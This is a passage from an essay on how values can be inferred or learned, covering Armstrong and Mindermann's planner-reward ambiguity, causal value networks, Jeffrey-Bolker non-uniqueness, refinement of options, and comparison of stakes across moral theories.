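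The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to specify the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer but do not prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation was a single symbol. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

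Their point can be put in terms of a likelihood, which is what a Bayesian would need:

P(π given R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π given R, p) × P(p)

This can't be calculated without P(p), the prior over planners. Suppose an observer begins with credence 0.5 that Ruth wants steak and 0.5 that she wants to avoid it. If he thinks there is a 95% chance that she always acts to get what she wants and a 5% chance that she always acts against it, her first steak order raises his credence that she wants steak to 0.95. If he gives the two planners equal chances because they are equally simple, his credence stays at 0.5, and in both cases further steak orders wouldn't change it.

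Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions" and describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem. The comparison is loose, because what Ruth wants is itself a fact. The difficulty is closer to inferring two unknown numbers from their sum. Other people may still be able to tell what Ruth wants, since people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like that they did not learn by observation alone.

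If Ruth says that she loves steak, that does not make these assumptions unnecessary, because her statement is more behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would produce it too. Looking inside her brain might help more, because the theorem assumes that the observer knows only her policy. But the observer would still have to decide which of the things he found there counted as wanting.

The compression account of values needs a similar assumption, that reward is a sign of what a person favours. "She values puzzles, and her brain rewards what she values" predicts a woman's rewards exactly as well as "she hates puzzles, and her brain rewards what she hates", and the sentences are equally short, so neither compresses the data better. Wentworth and Lorell use the assumption to exclude the second reading. The assumption is sensible, but no pattern in the woman's rewards could confirm it.

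### Values in a causal network

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) bases its proposal on the idea that an observer can infer more of a person's values if he knows how they depend on one another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this without seeing the cousin run away from a scorpion, from the cousin's probable wish to stay healthy and some ordinary beliefs about scorpions.

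De Font-Reaulx represents such reasoning with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and probabilities show how strongly each effect depends on its causes. The value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum, over every outcome x that o affects, of Impact(o, x)

Here r(*o*) is the outcome's intrinsic value for the person, and Impact is the difference that *o* makes to her prospects:

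Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x given o) + V(not x) × P(not x given o)] − [V(x) × P(x given not o) + V(not x) × P(not x given not o)]

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. With the vaccine her prospects are worth −1, and without it −3, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. (The full version replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with the probabilities of what would happen if someone brought *o* about, so that a mere symptom of good health doesn't get credit for causing it.)

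An ordinary utility function would contain the value of 2 that Miriam gives vaccination but not her reason for it. An observer with only that number might conclude that she enjoys injections. With the network, he can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and predict that she will also want to avoid an infected colleague.

The network also gives part of a rule for separating learning from change. If Miriam hears that this year's vaccine doesn't work and stops wanting it, the probabilities on one arrow have changed but her intrinsic values haven't. But the formula takes r as given. If she stopped minding illness for its own sake, r would change, and we couldn't tell from the network whether she had discovered something or simply changed. De Font-Reaulx's proposal is precise about instrumental values, which nobody in this dispute finds puzzling. The only way it explains of getting evidence about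 a final value is to work backwards from someone's behaviour or her other values, which requires assumptions about how rational she is.

### One set of preferences, two sets of probabilities

A causal network keeps probabilities and values separate from the start. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, one set of preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities, so a person's preferences may not be enough to recover both.

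Abram Demski explains why in *Probability is real and value is complex*, developing an observation by Vladimir Nesov and a geometrical picture by Scott Garrabrant. For each event E, multiply its probability by its desirability:

Q(E) = P(E) × V(E)

If two events exclude each other, P and Q for "one or the other" are the sums of their values for each event. We can therefore draw each event as an arrow on a graph, with P as its horizontal length and Q as its height, and combine such events by joining their arrows end to end. An event's desirability is Q divided by P, the slope of its arrow. Tilting or stretching the whole graph changes the slopes but, within limits, not their order, so the order of preference stays the same.

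In Demski's example, a traveller has to take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two equally probable worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Demski rotates the graph by 30 degrees. The figures below come from a simpler change, which subtracts half of Q from each P and leaves Q alone:

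| Possibility | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The old numbers give the left path a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. The new ones give 0.29 and −0.22. She goes left either way, and every other comparison between events in the table also has the same result under both sets of numbers.

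The old and new numbers differ on what is evidence for what. Her choice of path is not evidence about which world she is in under the old numbers, but under the new ones Left World has probability 0.29 if she goes left and 0.67 if she goes right. It doesn't help to look only at possibilities described in full detail, as Schwarz does in *A note on the scaling of desirability* to remove the influence of beliefs. The four rows are as detailed as this example allows, and their desirabilities still differ between the two sets of numbers.

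Demski suggests that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". On this view, it is natural to treat a probability as partly a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world. He later added that an agent can assign an expected value to every event without an underlying utility function. He thinks this is closer to how people reason, since they can compare two events fairly easily but can hardly compare two complete descriptions of the world.

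One commenter called the result a neat mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from what makes beliefs coherent, before introducing utility. This approach seems to describe people better, since they have opinions about probability as well as preferences. If the traveller says her choice of path tells her nothing about the world, the new numbers are wrong. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, mention other ways to make the numbers unique, such as adding judgements about which of two events is more probable. The numbers are also unique if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be.

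The result therefore gives little support to the view that goals and beliefs are the same kind of state. Each set of numbers still contains a probability and a desirability for every event, and the tilt does not make desirability respond to evidence. The result does make it harder to infer a person's likelihoods from her choices, because two descriptions that fit her preferences equally well can differ on whether she treats a fact as evidence for a value hypothesis.

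### Looking more closely at an option

London and Mohseni build on Jeffrey's theory to describe how someone might clarify her values before acting. She starts with a coarse description of her options and then divides one into more specific versions. For example, someone deciding whether to take a year off work might realise that she could spend it writing or travelling, and that she has never asked herself which she would prefer.

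Their main assumption, the *Refinement Reflection Principle*, relates her present valuation of an option A to the one she will have after thinking:

U₀(A) = the expected value of U₁(A)

If she expected to value the year off more highly after reflection, she should already value it more highly now. Suppose she values it at 5 and staying at work at 4. She thinks that, on reflection, either writing or travelling will turn out to be worth 8 and the other 2, but she has no idea which, and she thinks she is equally likely to do either. The average is 5, as the principle requires. But once she has reflected, she can choose the better option, so she expects to get 8. Reflecting first is therefore worth 3 to her, minus the value of the time it takes.

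London and Mohseni prove a general version of this. Reflection on an option that is currently best has a positive expected value if she loses nothing by reflecting and is uncertain about what she will conclude. The theory can also handle options that she hasn't thought of yet, by including a catch-all option, "something else", and dividing it up later. This is progress on awareness growth, which conditionalization alone can't describe.

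It is less clear that she has learned about her *values*. London and Mohseni illustrate their theory with an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A sceptic can say that neither person's wants changed and that they only discovered a way to divide the fruit.

The woman's discovery that writing is worth 8 to her is a better case, but the theory doesn't describe any evidence for it. Her prior is a distribution over the valuations she might have later, and no likelihood connects these valuations with observations. Nothing makes the later valuation more accurate than the earlier one, either. If she were about to take a drug that would randomly give her a passion for writing or for travel, she could have the same expectations and satisfy the same equation. London and Mohseni intend their theory for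 cases in which someone specifies more precisely what she already endorses, but the equation doesn't distinguish those cases from the drug case.

### Comparing what is at stake

Even with a perfect rule for updating credences in moral theories, a person would still need to compare how much is at stake according to each. Suppose a donor has to give a sum to either a hospital or an animal sanctuary. She has credence 0.9 in a theory on which only people matter, and it favours the hospital by 1 unit. She has credence 0.1 in a theory on which animals matter just as much, and it favours the sanctuary by *k* units. The expected advantage of the hospital is

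0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × k

The hospital is ahead by 0.4 when *k* is 5, but the choice switches to the sanctuary at *k* = 9, and the sanctuary is ahead by 1.1 when *k* is 20.

Neither theory fixes *k*. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Similarly, someone who was certain that animals matter would make the same choices whether her theory favoured the sanctuary by 1 unit or by 1,000. The size of the unit matters only when she weighs her theory against another, and neither theory includes a method for doing that. Moral evidence doesn't settle *k* either. A good argument might raise the donor's credence in the first theory to 0.95, but this only moves the flipping point to 19.

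Suppose she treats *k* as uncertain too, and gives equal credence to *k* = 1 and *k* = 100. The average is 50.5, so the sanctuary wins by 5.05 to 0.9. But she could just as well measure everything in the other theory's units. The sanctuary is then better by 1 unit if animals matter, and the hospital is better by either 1 unit or 0.01 if they don't, which averages 0.505. Now the hospital wins by about 0.45 to 0.1, only because she chose a different unit.

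The donor could remove the ambiguity with a convention, such as scoring the best option on each theory 1 and the worst 0. With only two options, the gap between them is 1 on each theory, so *k* is 1 and she should choose the hospital. But suppose there is a third option, burning the money, which on the first theory is a hundred times further below the hospital than the sanctuary is. The sanctuary now scores 0.99 on that theory. If the second theory still ranks the hospital lowest, the hospital's expected score is 0.9 and the sanctuary's is 0.991. The donor should then switch to the sanctuary because of an option she would never take.

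The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work London and Mohseni discuss, thought that someone who can't settle the weights of her values should consider every possible weighting and rule out only the options that do badly on all of them. The donor could then choose either charity, and could use other values to decide between them. This approach allows for what she doesn't know, but it stops her credences from affecting which options are acceptable. If every *k* is allowed, both options remain acceptable whether her credence in the first theory is 0.9 or 0.999.

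London and Mohseni suggest looking for an option that avoids the conflict. A project to stop a disease that people catch from livestock might be better than either charity on both theories, and the donor could then choose it without knowing *k*. Sometimes there will be no such option. They also mention theories that reject the comparison. On a Kantian view, things have a price but people have dignity, which it is wrong to treat as worth some amount of anything else.

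The problem is milder for hypotheses about one person's own values, which can share a unit such as the strength of her reward signals. The simplest form of Desire-as-Belief avoids the problem, but only by ignoring differences in importance.

The following table compares the main versions with the six requirements.

| Version | Value hypotheses | Prior | Likelihood | Common scale | Learning or change | Link to choice |
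|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences in moral theories | Moral theories | Each person's own | Each person's own | None agreed | Conditionalization, but not for new ideas | Expected value, if there is a scale |
| Beliefs about one's own values (Wentworth and Lorell) | Patterns in a person's rewards | Left open | Informal | Strength of reward, implicitly | The shorter description of the rewards | Expected utility |
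| Value reinforcement learning (Everitt and Hutter) | Utility functions | The designer must supply it | Reward equals utility | Units of reward | Values never change | Expected utility, with some actions forbidden |
| Goal-models (Ngo) | Not yet defined | None | None | None | None | Steering towards an ideal |
| Active inference | Target distributions | Usually a fixed target | None in the standard models | Log-probability | Target usually fixed | Expected free energy |
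| Causal networks (de Font-Reaulx) | Intrinsic values of outcomes | Left open | Assumes fairly rational behaviour | One person's values | For instrumental values only | Expected value |
| Refinement of options (London and Mohseni) | Valuations after reflection | The person's own expectations | None | One person's utilities | No test | The best option after reflection |
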